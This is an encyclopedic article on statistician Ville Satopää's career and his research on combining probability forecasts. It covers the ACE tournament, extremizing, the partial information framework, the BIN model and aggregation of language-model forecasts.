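# Ville Satopää: career and research on combining and improving forecasts

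## From Williams College and Wharton to INSEAD

Ville A. Satopää is a statistician and associate professor of technology and operations management at INSEAD, an international business school. He studies forecasting, particularly aggregation, which means combining several people's or models' forecasts of one event into a single forecast. Averaging, the obvious method, works well when forecasters look at the same evidence and err at random around the right answer, because the high errors cancel the low ones. It works less well when forecasters disagree because each knows something the others do not. Satopää encountered this second situation as a doctoral student, while working on a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community, and much of his later research grew out of it.

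### Education and posts

Satopää earned a BA in mathematics and computer science at Williams College in Massachusetts, and an MA and a PhD in statistics at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, according to INSEAD's *About Ville Satopää*. In an April 2024 interview, Thinkers50's *Mastering Forecasting*, he recalled that statistics appealed to him in college because he did not yet know which field he wanted to work in, and the methods would be useful in most of them. He came to prefer forecasting to other statistical work because the feedback is quick and hard to argue with: "you're either better than others and that's it."

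Lyle Ungar and Shane Jensen advised his dissertation, *Partial Information Framework* (2016), in which he traced disagreement among forecasters to differences in the information they use. He then joined INSEAD as an assistant professor. The faculty pages of the school's annual report, INSEAD's *Faculty*, record his promotion to associate professor with tenure, effective 1 September 2023. (The host of the 2024 interview still introduced him as an assistant professor, which was out of date by then.)

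### The ACE tournament and the Good Judgment Project

The tournament began with a call for proposals dated 30 June 2010 from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Researchers already knew that pooling forecasts tends to improve them. Route Fifty's *Spymasters in search of forecasting software to enhance intell analysis* (2010) reported IARPA's complaint that nobody had worked out the best way to pool them when one also has information about many forecasters and their past judgments. IARPA named the programme Aggregative Contingent Estimation, or ACE. In the programme summary, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation*, it asked for better ways to get probabilities from people, including probabilities conditional on some other event, and for mathematical rules that would weight each person by factors such as past performance,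 expertise and cognitive style. It also asked for good ways to present the result.

ACE ran from 2011 to 2015, in four seasons, with five competing teams. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes how each team built its own platform and recruited its own forecasters, but all answered the same questions so that IARPA could compare them directly. One question was whether all 17 Eurozone nations would ratify the expansion of the European bailout fund before 1 November 2011. Another, which Satopää recalled in 2024, was whether a Japanese whaling ship would enter Australian waters by a given date. He said the organisers tried to avoid questions that were hopeless or too easy, and aimed for events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening.

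Satopää's team was the Good Judgment Project (GJP), which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led from Pennsylvania. He was in about the second year of his doctorate when the tournament started, and he did statistical research for the group. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project recruited 2,365 forecasters through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science bloggers and word of mouth. Recruits needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests on cognitive style and ability, personality, political attitudes and knowledge of the world. The project paid them $150 for a minimum amount of participation, regardless of accuracy. The only reward for accuracy was status, through a leaderboard showing the top 20.

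These recruits did not think of themselves as experts. They rated their expertise on each question from 1 to 5, and only about a tenth of the ratings were a 4 or a 5.

They answered 166 yes-or-no questions between September 2011 and May 2013, but the team could submit only one number per question. "I had 1,000 people and probably 1,000 different opinions," Satopää told Thinkers50, and his job was to combine them into one submission. The data were also very sparse. The median question stayed open for 72 days and drew about 690 forecasters, but the median forecaster made only one forecast on it. On an average day, a question received roughly 13 or 14 forecasts. Most of the opinions the team had on any given day were therefore old, and the new ones came from a different small group of people each day. Standard time-series methods, which require an observation at nearly every point in time, could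 not handle such sparse data.

### Probability forecasts, the Brier score and calibration

A probability forecast states the chance, from 0 to 1, that an event will happen. Some philosophers and economists have doubted that one can attach such a number to a one-off event; Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among them. A single forecast is hard to judge, because a forecaster who gives a conflict a 35% chance of ending this year is not necessarily wrong if it does not end. Satopää said in the 2024 interview that only a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 can be flatly wrong. Anything in between has to be judged along with many others.

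Calibration is one way to judge forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 35% chance happen about 35% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. ACE forecasters knew that their Brier scores would determine their standing. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions, so lower scores are better.

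Two perfectly calibrated forecasters can have different Brier scores. Suppose one gives a probability of 0.35 for each of 100 events, and 35 of them happen. The squared error is (0.35 − 1)² = 0.4225 for each event that happens and (0.35 − 0)² = 0.1225 for each one that does not, so the Brier score is 0.35 × 0.4225 + 0.65 × 0.1225 = 0.2275. A better-informed forecaster gives 0.80 for 40 of the same events, of which 32 happen, and 0.05 for the other 60, of which 3 happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has a Brier score of 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.0475 = 0.0925.

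Unlike the first forecaster, who knew only the overall rate, the second could tell the questions apart. Statisticians call this quality sharpness, meaning how far the forecasts move from the long-run frequency. For Satopää and colleagues, the goal of aggregation is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes 0.35 but reports 0.20 should expect a score of 0.35 × 0.64 + 0.65 × 0.04 = 0.25, which is worse than the 0.2275 expected from reporting 0.35. Scoring rules with this property are called "proper".

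### The Pennsylvania collaborators

Satopää's co-authors at Pennsylvania came from several departments. Tetlock, a political psychologist, had already spent years measuring how well political experts predict, the subject of his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Mellers studies how people make decisions. In 2014 she and others on the project published evidence that extremizing, or moving an aggregated probability closer to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, can improve forecasts of international events.

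Jonathan Baron, also a psychologist, worked on the reasons for extremizing, a technique that earlier researchers had used with little theory behind it. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar credit Baron and his co-authors with two intuitive justifications for it. Dean Foster, a statistician at Wharton, had written with Rakesh Vohra in 1998 on empirical calibration, the match between forecasts and frequencies in an observed run of events. Satopää's theoretical work uses a related definition, in which calibration is a property of the joint probability distribution of forecast and outcome.

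Ungar is a computer scientist who works on machine learning. He advised Satopää's dissertation and co-wrote both of the 2014 papers named here. Robin Pemantle, a mathematician who had co-written a paper on proper scoring in 1997, joined Satopää and Ungar in building a formal probability model of forecasters who hold different pieces of the evidence.

### Winning the tournament and beating the analysts

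In 2024, Satopää told Thinkers50 that extremizing was one reason the team won ACE and one reason the pooled predictions of lay forecasters were "much more accurate" than those of intelligence analysts, who supposedly had classified information about the events.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which draws on the tournament's data, confirms that GJP won. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler put its margin over the other four teams at 35% to 72%, though both work for Good Judgment, the company that continued the project's methods, and so have an interest in the figure. It is harder to say how much of the margin came from extremizing, because the project also selected, trained and teamed up its forecasters. When IARPA (2017) released the forecasting data to the public, it singled out the finding that averaging the forecasters with the best records beats relying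 on individuals. It therefore seems fair to call extremizing "one of the reasons" GJP won.

On 1 November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote, citing a participant in the project, that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. Published support for the claim came later, from a study by the IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues. They used 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014 to compare GJP with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal exchange where intelligence staff traded on the outcomes of events and prices served as probabilities. GJP's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, and they do not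 know what his figure was based on.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by the forum users technicalities and Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb, is the most detailed criticism of how people have used this result. Its main point is that the study compared different forecasters and different ways of combining forecasts at the same time. The GJP method took recent forecasts from selected forecasters, weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile, and then extremized the result. The analysts' forecasts came from a market, apparently with little trading, and such markets tend to do worse than a well-built poll. When GJP's own forecasters traded in a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. The plain average of GJP's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts.

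Another objection is that Goldstein and colleagues tried some twenty algorithms and picked the best after the results were in, which makes the winning method look better than it is. They replied that several other GJP methods came within 2% of it. This largely meets the objection, since luck in choosing among such similar methods could not account for a gap of a third.

Other doubts concern who was on each side. The GJP pool mixed a small number of superforecasters, the top 2% of GJP's forecasters, with a much larger number of ordinary participants, though many people have described the study as a victory for superforecasters. A commenter on the Arb post who had co-written a white paper on government forecasting noted that analysts chose which questions to trade on. Some may therefore have been guessing outside their specialty, such as a Horn of Africa specialist forecasting the price of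 the rouble. Much of the information about the market remains classified, so outsiders cannot check this.

It is also unclear how well the market represented the written reports that analysts ordinarily produce. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and posted the same questions on the market, which proved significantly more accurate. If that result holds, GJP beat the more accurate of the two. But the reports expressed their forecasts in words, and Stastny and Lehner had to ask five other analysts to turn the words into probabilities. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, replied that these five had first given their own forecasts on the same questions. The accuracy of their readings correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with the accuracy of their own forecasts, so the study may have measured how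 well these five could forecast more than how accurate the reports were.

Satopää's second claim is right about GJP's best aggregate and the analysts' market, but unproven for lay people and analysts in general. "Lay" is also a loose word for the recruits, who all had degrees and many of whom came through research centres and professional societies. These objections weaken the popular version of the story more than they weaken his explanation. If the two groups performed about equally in markets and GJP's plain average lost, then most of the advantage must have come from how the team combined its forecasts, as he says. But the study cannot show how much of it came from extremizing and how much from the weighting, and nobody has published a test of the same algorithm on the analysts' own probabilities.

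### Teaching, awards and applied work

At INSEAD, Satopää teaches forecasting and business model analysis to MBA students, Bayesian analysis and stochastic processes to doctoral students, and a course on artificial intelligence in business to executives. INSEAD lists a Best Teacher Award in the MBA programme and several Deans' Commendations for teaching. He won his main research prize, the student paper competition of the Section on Bayesian Statistical Science, as a student in 2015. In 2024 Thinkers50, which follows new management ideas, put him on its Radar list of 30 rising thinkers.

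He has also applied Bayesian statistics outside politics. He has worked on ranking hospitals by their death rates for particular diseases, and in 2017 he wrote about making such rankings more accurate. With other co-authors, he used Walmart's sales records for thousands of products to predict sales over the following months. Each prediction was a probability distribution, so a planner could see the chance of an unusually good or bad month as well as the most likely figure. He and S. Y. Chun also wrote an article, which appears in INSEAD Knowledge's *Ville Satopää*, on how companies can run airline miles and other loyalty programmes to increase profits and customer engagement.

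## Turning many probability forecasts into one

### Why the simple average fell short

In the first year of the ACE tournament, the Good Judgment Project tried several ways of combining its forecasters' answers. It gave more weight to people who did well on tests of intelligence, numeracy and political knowledge, gave less weight to older forecasts, and extremized the resulting average, pushing it away from 0.5. In *The Good Judgment Project*, Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012) reported that extremizing helped most, a benefit they called "striking", and that weighting by test scores helped least.

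Averaging the forecasts and then pushing the average towards 0 or 1 worked much better than pushing each forecast before averaging. The team controlled the strength of the push with a single number, using values between 3 and 4. Ungar and colleagues saw no reason why these values should suit every question. If all the forecasters gave the same answer, one could argue for not adjusting it.

They had two explanations for why the average was too close to 0.5. The first is that people's errors do not cancel when the right forecast is near 0 or 1. If a well-informed person would give an event a 0.9 chance, other people can be at most 0.1 too high, but they can be far too low. The second is that people who know little about a question sensibly answer close to 0.5. If half the crowd knows nothing and says 0.5, while the other half has good evidence and says 0.9, the average is 0.7, even though nobody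 has evidence against 0.9.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues developed both ideas in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). They pointed out that the squeezing of errors at the ends of the scale does not affect the median, which may be why the median came a close second to the pushed average in the project's 2012 comparison.

### The 2014 logit method

One way around the squeezing is to use a scale that has no ends. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, while 0.9 has 2.2, 0.99 has 4.6, and 0.1 has −2.2. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, built their method on this scale. It has four steps:

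1. Convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).
2. Average the log-odds.
3. Multiply the average by a factor a.
4. Convert the result, L, back to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

For example, forecasts of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90 have log-odds of 0.41, 1.39 and 2.20. The average of these log-odds is 1.33, which converts back to a probability of 0.79. Multiplying this average by a = 2 gives 2.66, and the combined forecast becomes 0.93, which is higher than any of the three. An ordinary average always stays within the range of the forecasts. If a is 1, the method only averages the log-odds, and if a is below 1, it pulls the combined forecast towards 0.5.

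If experts' log-odds are typically only half as large as their evidence warrants, averaging them cancels the experts' individual errors, and multiplying the average by a factor of 2 corrects their shared caution.

Satopää and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, and it beat several widely used alternatives. Because the method estimates only one number, a, it has little risk of overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in past data that will not recur. But the data did not determine a very precisely. According to the forum post *Aggregating forecasts*, its best values lay between 1.161 and 3.921. An average of 0.70 becomes 0.73 at the low end and 0.97 at the high end.

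A separate study gives an idea of how much such methods can gain. Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, compared several models that differed in whether they corrected the forecasts before or after averaging, and on which scale. Their best simple model corrected each person's forecasts first and then averaged the log-odds. It improved on the Brier score of simple averaging by 26.7% and did better on 86% of the questions. (If the correction just multiplies everyone's log-odds by the same factor, this is the same as Satopää's method, because on the log-odds scale it makes no difference which step comes first.)

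Users of the logit method have to choose a, usually by finding the value that would have worked best on past questions. This requires a record of resolved questions, and the method can fail if the new crowd or the new questions differ from the old ones. Users also have to decide what to do with forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, which have infinite log-odds. In 2012 this was one reason the project got poor results with log-odds. Satopää later replaced such forecasts with 0.001 and 0.999, but even then one forecast of 0.001 cancels about eight forecasts of 0.70.

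### Shared and separate evidence

The logit method corrects the average but provides no explanation of how large the correction should be. Suppose an event has a 50% probability before anyone looks at the evidence (its prior probability), and two people each forecast 70%. If both saw the same evidence, the second forecast adds no information, so the combined forecast should stay at 70%.

Now suppose their evidence is independent given the outcome. This means that once we know whether the event happens, learning one person's evidence doesn't help us predict the other's. Each person's evidence has moved the odds from 1 to 0.70/0.30, or 7/3. The combined odds are therefore (7/3)² = 5.44, which is a probability of 5.44/6.44 = 0.845. The logit method gives the same answer with a = 2, because doubling the average of two log-odds is the same as adding them.

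With N such people, the right factor would be N. A best factor between 1 and 4 for a large crowd therefore suggests that its members share most of their evidence. This inference is rough because the fitted factor also corrects for any general tendency to be too cautious.

The best way to combine two forecasts of 0.70 depends on whether the forecasters used the same information, and nobody can tell that from the numbers alone. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar illustrated this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two people each see it land heads once. Both correctly say there is a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. The best combined forecast is 2/3 if they watched the same flip and 4/5 if they watched different flips.

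### The partial information framework

In his dissertation and his work with Pemantle and Ungar, Satopää argued that forecasters disagree more often because they read different articles, or take different things from the same one, than because of measurement error. Statisticians had usually given measurement error as the explanation, assuming that each forecaster perceives an event's true probability with some random error. He and his co-authors criticised the existing practice, including his own logit method, for relying on an implausible model to justify averaging and then extremizing the average to correct it. In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, he extended the criticism to every method that keeps the combined forecast between the lowest and highest individual ones.

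In the partial information framework, each forecaster is calibrated and reports the probability of the event given the information they use. The ideal combined forecast is the one someone with all the forecasters' information would make. But the person combining the forecasts usually sees only the forecasts themselves, so the best achievable result is the probability of the event given those forecasts, which Satopää and his co-authors call the revealed aggregator.

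Calculating it requires a model of who knows what. Their model represents all the relevant evidence as a line of length 1, covered with tiny positive and negative signals. The event happens if the signals add up to more than zero. Their sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the prior probability is 50%. A forecaster sees the sum, X, of the signals on a part of the line with length δ. The sum of the unseen signals has mean 0 and variance 1 − δ, so the forecaster reports Φ(X/√(1 − δ)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A forecaster who sees none of the line always reports 0.5, and one who sees all of it reports 0 or 1 and is always right.

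Suppose that N forecasters each see the same amount δ, and that any two of them have a share λ of it in common. To combine their forecasts, one applies the inverse of Φ to each, averages the results, multiplies by

γ√(1 − δ)/√(1 − γδ), where γ = N/(1 + (N − 1)λ),

and applies Φ to convert back. For two people who each say 0.70 and each see 30% of the evidence, the results are:

| Share of their evidence in common (λ) | Multiplier | Combined forecast |
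|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.700 |
| 50% | 1.44 | 0.775 |
| 0% | 2.65 | 0.917 |

The less the forecasters' evidence overlaps, the more the average needs extremizing. The last figure is higher than the 0.845 in the earlier example because here the two people's signals are independent before the outcome is known, whereas in the earlier example they were independent given the outcome.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar also proved that when forecasters know different amounts, moving the combined forecast slightly closer to 0 or 1 is more likely to improve it than worsen it. It can still worsen the forecast on a particular question, because the ideal multiplier is below 1 for some sets of forecasts and evidence.

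The model helps explain why the average forecast of a team of superforecasters in the tournament often needed little or no extremizing. Superforecasters knew a lot and shared it with their teammates, so each forecast already contained most of what the team knew. Extremizing also seemed less necessary the more expertise people claimed on a question. The model accounts for this only if the self-declared experts also had a larger share of their evidence in common, because when that share stays the same, the average forecast of people who know more needs more extremizing.

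The revealed aggregator needs no past outcomes. It estimates δ from how far the forecasts are from 0.5, and λ from how similar they are. Satopää and colleagues tried it on 123 questions that 44 superforecasters had answered, using only forecasts from each question's first three days. The simple average had a Brier score of 0.132, the average of log-odds 0.128 and the revealed aggregator 0.123. Always forecasting the overall rate at which the events happened, about 19%, would have scored 0.152. The revealed aggregator improved on simple averaging by about 7%, but the set of questions was fairly small, and they presented the test as a demonstration, not a thorough evaluation.

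Using this version means assuming that the prior is 50% and that all the forecasters are calibrated and equally well informed. The method treats extreme forecasts as a sign of knowledge and differences between forecasts as a sign of separate evidence. If the forecasters were guessing wildly, it would therefore extremize their average when it should move it toward 50%.

### The regularized aggregator and braggR

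Satopää's next method, in *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* (2022), deals with this problem by allowing for noise. It relies on the fact that rational forecasters with a common prior can disagree only to a limited extent. If half a crowd says 5% and the other half says 95%, one half is badly wrong, and calibrated forecasters who are that confident should rarely be so wrong. The aggregator treats any disagreement beyond what differences in evidence could produce as noise. This "regularizes" it by limiting how much information it can infer from scattered forecasts.

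On the four years of tournament data, the regularized aggregator had a Brier score around 20% better than simple averaging and 10% to 25% better than other common methods. Nearly all of the advantage came from better calibration; the aggregator was not much better at telling which events would happen. A well-chosen extremizing factor can also improve calibration, but the user has to estimate it from resolved questions, whereas the regularized aggregator can work on a single question with no history.

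In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues later found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while Bayesian aggregators also reduce bias and draw more information from the crowd.

Satopää (2021) released the method as braggR, a free package for the statistical language R. It takes at least two forecasts, all strictly between 0 and 1, and draws random samples (a million by default) to estimate the combined forecast. It also shows how uncertain that estimate is. According to *Revealed Aggregator* in the braggR documentation, the user must supply either the forecasters' common prior or a probability distribution for it, so the software does not quite fit Satopää's description of the aggregator as requiring "no user intervention". A prior of 0.5 is easy to enter but often wrong, since many forecasting questions are about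 events that usually do not happen.

### When extremizing overshoots

Suppose two forecasters each put an event at 0.30, and its prior probability was 0.20. Both have found evidence that makes it more likely. If their evidence is independent given the outcome, the formula in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) multiplies their odds and divides by the prior odds, which gives (3/7)²/(1/4) = 0.735, or a probability of 0.42. The logit method with a = 2 gives 0.16, lower than either forecast even though both forecasters found evidence for the event, because it moves an average below 0.5 closer to 0.

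*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) explains that the error comes from counting the prior twice. Each person's log-odds already include the prior, so anyone who adds them up has to subtract it once. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes extremizing more precisely as moving directly away from a prior probability, and credits this version to later work by Satopää and by Lichtendahl and colleagues.

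Sometimes the average should become less extreme even when the prior is 50%, an adjustment that researchers call antiextremizing. For example, one forecaster may have read everything that another has read, and more. If the better-informed forecaster says 0.55 and the other says 0.75, the right combined forecast is 0.55, because the second forecaster knows nothing that the first doesn't. The average of 0.65 is already too extreme, and extremizing it by a fixed factor above 1 would push it even further from 0.55.

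Jaime Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, objected that estimating the factor as the 2014 paper did means picking the best value in hindsight, which may overfit. He turned instead to a theoretical result by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, who imagined an adversary arranging the experts' information to make the combined forecast as bad as possible. They assumed that each additional expert brings less new information than the one before, which is false when pieces of evidence are useful only together. Under this assumption, the best factor against the adversary approaches about 1.73 as the number of experts grows, and it is used to move the forecast away from a baseline such as the prior.

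Sevilla tested Neyman and Roughgarden's factor on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, giving recent forecasts more weight. Averaging the probabilities gave a Brier score of 0.122, and averaging the log-odds gave 0.116. Using the factor to push the log-odds average away from a probability of 0.5 lowered the score to 0.111, the same as with a factor of 1.55 that Sevilla had chosen to fit these questions. This is fairly good evidence that the benefit of extremizing is not just overfitting. However, the benefit was smaller than in the tournament studies, and about half of the total improvement came from switching to log-odds.

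When Sevilla pushed the forecasts away from 36%, the share of the questions that resolved "yes", the score improved further, to 0.106. Forecasters could not have known that share exactly in advance, though Sevilla found it fairly stable over time. Neyman was more cautious. He noted that the theory concerns estimates of quantities, not log-odds, and thought that people should still choose the factor from data. In a comment on the post, one of the theory's two authors suspected that a fixed factor is not the best approach, because experts whose forecasts are closer together probably share more information, and one should then extremize less. Satopää's revealed aggregator already makes this adjustment.

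### Pools of language models

Researchers also combine forecasts from large language models. In 2024 Schoenegger and colleagues took the median of twelve models' forecasts, and later work has compared more methods. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes ten separate forecasts of each question. Averaging them was far more accurate than relying on one, though most of the benefit came from the first few. Taking the median or dropping the highest and lowest forecasts worked about as well. One would expect this if runs of the same system differ mainly by chance. The measurement-error view that Satopää rejected for human crowds may describe such a pool reasonably well, in which case the combined forecast would need extremizing only if the system is generally too cautious.

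Pools of different language models are closer to the problem Satopää studied. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected 15 models' forecasts on 254 questions from the prediction site Manifold Markets. He used 160 older questions to train two methods of weighting the models and tested them on 94 newer ones, because some models might have seen the older questions' outcomes in their training data. Both methods, a logistic regression and a small neural network, beat every individual model and all four standard formulas, including the median and the average of log-odds. The two did about equally well, which suggests that a weighted sum of the models' forecasts provides most of the benefit.

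Douven describes averaging log-odds as a form of extremizing, since it usually gives a more extreme result than averaging probabilities. But none of his four formulas multiplies the average by a fitted factor, as the 2014 method does. A logistic regression can both weight the models and make the result more extreme, so it is unclear how much of its advantage a single extremizing factor would have provided.

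*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites Satopää's 2014 and 2016 papers among the reasons for its choice of methods. One of its rules multiplies each model's log-odds by its own learned weight and adds the results. If all the weights are equal, this is the 2014 method, with *a* equal to the sum of the weights. To compare this rule with a weighted sum of the probabilities, Peng, Luo and colleagues divided 70 models and setups from the public benchmark ForecastBench into 16 groups. They wanted to see whether two weaker models could together match the best one in their group.

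With the weighted sum of probabilities, at least one weaker pair matched or beat the best model in 11 of the 16 groups, and came within 5% of its Brier score in all 16. Each group had about 70 such pairs on average, so a typical pair might not do as well. Correcting the calibration of single models could not generally explain the gains, and adding more models did not consistently help. Peng and colleagues also cite a finding by Aitchison and colleagues that forecasts from the leading models can be highly correlated, so a somewhat weaker but different model may add more to a pool. In Satopää's terms, the leading models share much of their evidence, so their agreement is a weak reason to extremize.

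## Finding out why some forecasters are more accurate

### Bias, information and noise

Barbara Mellers once showed Satopää a histogram of people's forecasts and called the wide variation among them noise. He asked how she knew. The forecasters might have disagreed because they knew different things, in which case some of the variation was information. He told Thinkers50 that this exchange led them to look for a way to separate noise from information. They soon realised they also had to allow for bias, a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low.

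They developed the resulting BIN (bias, information and noise) model with Tetlock and Marat Salikhov, an INSEAD PhD graduate whom Satopää introduced in INSEAD Knowledge's *The Secret Ingredients of Superforecasting*. According to the podcast page for Global Guessing's *Satopää and Salikhov on Bias, Information, and Noise Model of Forecasting*, the collaboration resulted from a chance overlap at INSEAD.

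Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) explain the three parts in *Bias, Information, Noise* with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses should say 0.25. Someone who learns the result of the first toss should say 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. Over many rounds, the second person's forecasts have a variance of 0.0625. Their covariance with the outcome, which measures how far the two move together, is also 0.0625. All of the variation is therefore useful, so this forecaster has information of 0.0625 and no noise.

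Another forecaster hears the results of two tosses but doesn't know that one is from an unrelated coin. This person forecasts 1 if both are heads and 0 otherwise. The forecast's covariance with the outcome is still 0.0625, but its variance has risen to 0.1875. The amount of information is the same as before, and the remaining 0.125 of the variance is noise.

A biased forecaster might believe that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. After seeing the first toss, this person forecasts either 0% or 60%. These forecasts average 30%, but the event happens only 25% of the time.

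In this example, the noise reduces accuracy more than the bias does. The forecaster who correctly uses the first toss has an expected Brier score of 0.125, and the biased one scores 0.13. The noisy one scores 0.25, which is worse than the 0.1875 scored by a forecaster who knows nothing and always gives a probability of 0.25.

### The BIN model

For real events, the model builds on the partial information framework, in which an event happens if all the relevant signals add up to more than zero. Their sum, Z\*, is normally distributed with mean μ\* and variance 1, so the event's base rate is Φ(μ\*). Nobody observes Z\* directly. Each forecaster has an interpretation, Z, of the signals they have seen, some of which may be irrelevant. The three parts are:

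- Bias: μ = E[Z] − E[Z\*]
- Information: γ = Cov(Z, Z\*)
- Noise: δ = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*)

The symbols γ and δ had other meanings in the earlier formulas for combining forecasts. Information ranges from 0, for someone who knows nothing, to 1, for someone who knows everything, while noise has no upper limit.

The forecaster reports Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), which would be the right probability if there were no bias or noise. Satopää and his co-authors assume that forecasters do not know about their own bias and noise, and so do not correct for them. They need this assumption because forecasters who knew about these errors would correct for them, and their forecasts would then look exactly like those of an unbiased, noise-free forecaster with less information, γ²/(γ + δ). They defend the assumption by noting that the Brier score gives forecasters a reason to remove any error they know about.

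The model compares two groups of forecasters who answered the same questions. It estimates one value each of bias, information and noise for each group, so it describes group averages, not individual forecasters. Because the estimation is Bayesian, it also gives the probability that, for example, one group is less noisy than the other. *BINtools* (Satopää, Salikhov and Moreno, 2022) is a free R package that implements the model.

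If one group is better in all three respects, it is not straightforward to work out how much each contributes to its advantage. Suppose a group has no information and so much noise that its members say 0 or 1 at random. On questions with a 50% base rate, their expected Brier score is 0.5. Giving them perfect information first does not help, because the noise still makes their forecasts random. Removing the noise then improves their score from 0.5 to 0.

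But if the noise is removed first, everyone forecasts 0.5 and the score falls to 0.25, and perfect information then lowers it to 0. The solution is to average each part's contribution over both orders, which credits 0.375 of the reduction in score to removing noise and 0.125 to adding information. Game theorists call these averages Shapley values. With three parts, there are six orders to average.

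### Training, teams and superforecasters

Satopää and colleagues used the model to study three methods that had made the Good Judgment Project's forecasters more accurate. The project gave some people, chosen at random, a tutorial on probability that taught them to look at how often similar events had happened, average several sources, and watch for errors such as overconfidence. It also randomly assigned some people to online teams of about 10 to 15, whose members debated the questions but each made their own forecasts. Finally, it put each year's superforecasters into elite teams the following year.

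The analysis covered yes-or-no questions open for at most 180 days, with 87 to 191 questions in each comparison. Satopää and colleagues coded the answers so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and such changes happened about a fifth of the time. They used the forecasts in place 30 days before each question was resolved. The percentages below are the estimated reductions in the first group's expected Brier score.

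| Comparison | Actual Brier scores | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.21, 0.19 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Untrained and trained teams | 0.18, 0.16 | 10.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Untrained individuals and untrained teams | 0.22, 0.18 | 8.3% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19, 0.14 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14, 0.08 | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
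| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19, 0.08 | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% |

Noise reduction contributed most in every comparison. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) recall in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that this surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to reduce cognitive biases and expected the teams to prevent groupthink and share information. They attribute over half of the gain from each of the three methods to noise reduction, but the share was about 45% for teamwork among trained forecasters.

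The probability that the better group had less noise was close to 1 in every comparison. The superforecasters also almost certainly had more information than the trained teams, but the probability that they had less bias was only 0.73, so the estimated 10% contribution from bias is uncertain.

The model also estimates how much a group would gain by eliminating each problem. Removing all noise would cut the expected Brier score by 49% to 56%, depending on the group. Removing all bias would cut it by 17% to 35%, and having perfect information would cut it by 15% to 27%.

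The estimates suggest that Mellers was mostly right about ordinary forecasters. Among untrained individuals, noise made up about 73% of the variance in their interpretations. Among superforecasters it was about 32%, so most of the variation in their forecasts was information. (These shares include variation from one question to another as well as disagreement on the same question.)

Satopää and colleagues suspect that training reduced noise by helping people turn vague hunches into numbers. Someone who understands that a probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, and 0.90 only 9 to 1, should use the two more consistently. In teams, members could see each other's forecasts, and a wild one could lower its author's status. The researchers also concluded that superforecasters owe their success more to discipline than to unusually clever readings of the news, which earlier publications by Mellers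 and Tetlock had emphasised.

### Superforecasters near the deadline

Satopää and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the last 60 days before a question resolved and found that noise reduction was important throughout. Reducing bias mattered more early on, while teams and superforecasters gained more from information later, as more news came out.

In one exception to their advantage, the superforecasters became more biased than the trained teams about ten days before resolution. Satopää (2023) calls this a "bias blip" in his teaching slides, *Bias, Information, Noise*. The superforecasters' average forecast had fallen below the rate at which changes happened, so they were too confident that nothing would change in the time left.

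The suggested explanation is that they were trying to finish first. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5%. If the event does not happen, their score improves from 0.0025 to 0.000025, and many such small gains could decide the ranking. If it does happen, the penalty is severe. On average, exaggerating makes the score worse (0.0495 instead of 0.0475), but a person who cares only about winning may take that risk.

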